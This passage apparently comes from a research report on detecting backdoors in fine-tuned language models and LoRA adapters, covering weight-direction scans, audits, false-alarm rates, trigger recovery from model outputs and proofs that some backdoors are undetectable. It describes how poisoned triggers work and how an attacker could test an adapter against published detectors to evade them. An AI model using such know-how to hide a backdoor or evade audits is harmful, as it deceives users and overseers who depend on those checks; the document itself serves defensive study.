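The directions also react to the trigger before the backdoor works. The researchers saved these models every 100 training steps, and the backdoor began to work at around step 250. At step 100, WeightWatch already flagged every triggered prompt for two of the three trigger types. These results show that the directions can be used to detect the trigger, but not that intervening on them would change the backdoor behavior.

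#### Audits of released models

WeightWatch can also help auditors discover what a model learned in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they had a language model summarise the ten conversations with the highest cosine similarity to it and the ten with the lowest. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the other two had one or two each. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and the researchers found such prompts in OLMo's public training data.

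The audit does not find everything. No direction was labelled as political, although political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples. More importantly for backdoors, the audit can only find behaviours that occur in the million conversations, which would almost certainly not include a secret trigger.

### Why nearly identical spectra can be separable

Two groups separated poisoned from clean adapters well, even though Yang and colleagues found nearly identical singular values with and without a backdoor. WeightWatch's result is compatible with that finding because the method uses the directions of the update, not their sizes. In one model with a backdoor from poisoned human feedback, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others was only the twelfth largest in its matrix.

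The other two detectors depend less on the size of a difference than on how it compares with the variation among clean models. In Lelle's 1.5B adapters, poisoning raised $s$ by only about 4%, which would be hard to see on a plot of singular values, but the clean adapters varied even less. Yang and colleagues' projector might therefore also contain a small, consistent difference that only a comparison with many clean training runs would reveal.

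The training setup can also make a backdoor more visible. If an adapter can change only four matrices in one layer, the backdoor has to share those matrices with the legitimate task and may account for a large part of the update. A fixed output such as "HACKED" probably makes it more visible too. Yang and colleagues also used a fixed output in their attacks, but they trained a projector with millions of free weights.

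Adapters in a public repository also vary in ways that these experiments held constant. Lelle trained every adapter for 200 steps at the same learning rate, and longer training would probably increase the norms of clean adapters too. A threshold set using one training recipe could therefore flag clean adapters that were trained for longer. Before anyone can rely on these detectors, someone needs to test them on benign adapters that other people trained for their own purposes.

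### How many false alarms to expect

Zero false alarms in a small test is compatible with a substantial false-alarm rate. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no false alarm on $n$ clean adapters is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that we can't exclude with 95% confidence makes this probability 0.05:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested only 50 clean adapters per model, so the true rate of false positives could be almost 6%. By the same calculation, their method could still miss almost 6% of poisoned adapters, even though it detected all 50 in the test.

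Lelle's four clean adapters provide even less evidence, because Lelle set the threshold at their highest value, which ruled out false alarms among them. By the ranking argument behind the WeightWatch bound, a fifth clean adapter trained with the same recipe would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding that threshold.

Low error rates can still produce mostly false flags when backdoors are rare. Suppose that a repository has 100,000 adapters, 100 of which are poisoned, and that a detector catches 99% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

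| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Clean (99,900) | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged adapters, or 9%, are poisoned. At a false-alarm rate of 6%, under 2% of flagged adapters would be poisoned. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is this low would require testing around 3,000 clean adapters without a single false alarm.

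Such a detector would still be useful for deciding which adapters to examine more closely, since it reduces 100,000 candidates to about 1,100. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 98 poisoned and ten clean adapters would remain. Lelle combined the weight statistic with a behavioural test, which puts various phrases in front of injections and checks whether any of them changes the filter's answer. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the behavioural test missed six poisoned adapters, and the weight statistic caught all six. On the 7B model the weight statistic added nothing, but the behavioural test worked with its old threshold.

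### Recovering the trigger by running the model

An auditor who can run the model may not need to guess the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) search for it in the model's own outputs, because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. They prompt the model with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, collect 510 outputs, and extract strings that recur. They rank these strings by three signs of a trigger, then test the top ten: the string receives little attention from later tokens, it makes the output more predictable, and it changes the output from the normal one. The method detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed output and five of six whose backdoor produces vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as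 high as 21%. The method needs neither the original weights nor a set of labelled models, and it gives the auditor a working trigger to check. The search doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor.

The method depends on memorisation, and some backdoors are harder to extract this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter, rather than by a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor. This tested only the scanner's first step, but Bullwinkel and colleagues also name variable triggers as a limitation.

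### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

All of these experiments used attackers who made no attempt to evade the detector in question. Cryptographers have studied what an attacker who controls the whole training process could achieve. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, use a definition that Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2022. Let $D$ be any test that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". Its advantage is

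$$\Big|\Pr[D(M_{\text{backdoored}}) = 1] - \Pr[D(M_{\text{honest}}) = 1]\Big|$$

where the probabilities include the randomness of training. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, even when it receives the model's full architecture and weights. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that can only query the model.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger kind of undetectability, which limits the advantage of every test, however much computing power it uses. The limit isn't zero, but it shrinks as the network's first layer compresses its input more. The theorems make different assumptions:

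| Theorem | What the auditor sees | Honest models it covers | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first result | Outputs | Any | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second result | Weights | Random Fourier features, a simple model with random components | A problem called continuous learning with errors is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Any network, if the developer obfuscates it before release | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
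| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Pretrained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Networks with a fixed random first layer, later layers that neither shrink nor stretch distances too much, and whole-number inputs | None |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs do the same thing, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. Unlike the other backdoors in this report, the one built by Bogdanov and colleagues lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. Another part of their theorem states that nobody can efficiently find such inputs without the secret, and this part does need a cryptographic assumption.

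These theorems rule out a detector that is guaranteed to work on every model, so a clean weight scan can't prove that a model has no backdoor. An undetectable backdoor may still be removable, although Kalavasis and colleagues say they can modify theirs to withstand the defences they consider.

The theorems don't imply that backdoors from ordinary data poisoning are hard to detect. Someone who plants poisoned web pages controls a few training examples but not how the developer initialises or trains the model, so the resulting weights need not resemble those of a clean model. In Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the backdoored and clean models have the same training data, and only the trainer is dishonest.

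Someone who uploads a malicious LoRA adapter is closer to the attacker in the theorems, because they control the training and can test the result against any published detector before releasing it. But none of these theorems covers ordinary LoRA adapters for language models. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their result to language models by assuming that the developer obfuscates the model and that a suitable method exists for hiding messages in text. How well an attacker could hide a backdoor in an ordinary adapter is still an empirical question, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues leave open for their own detector.
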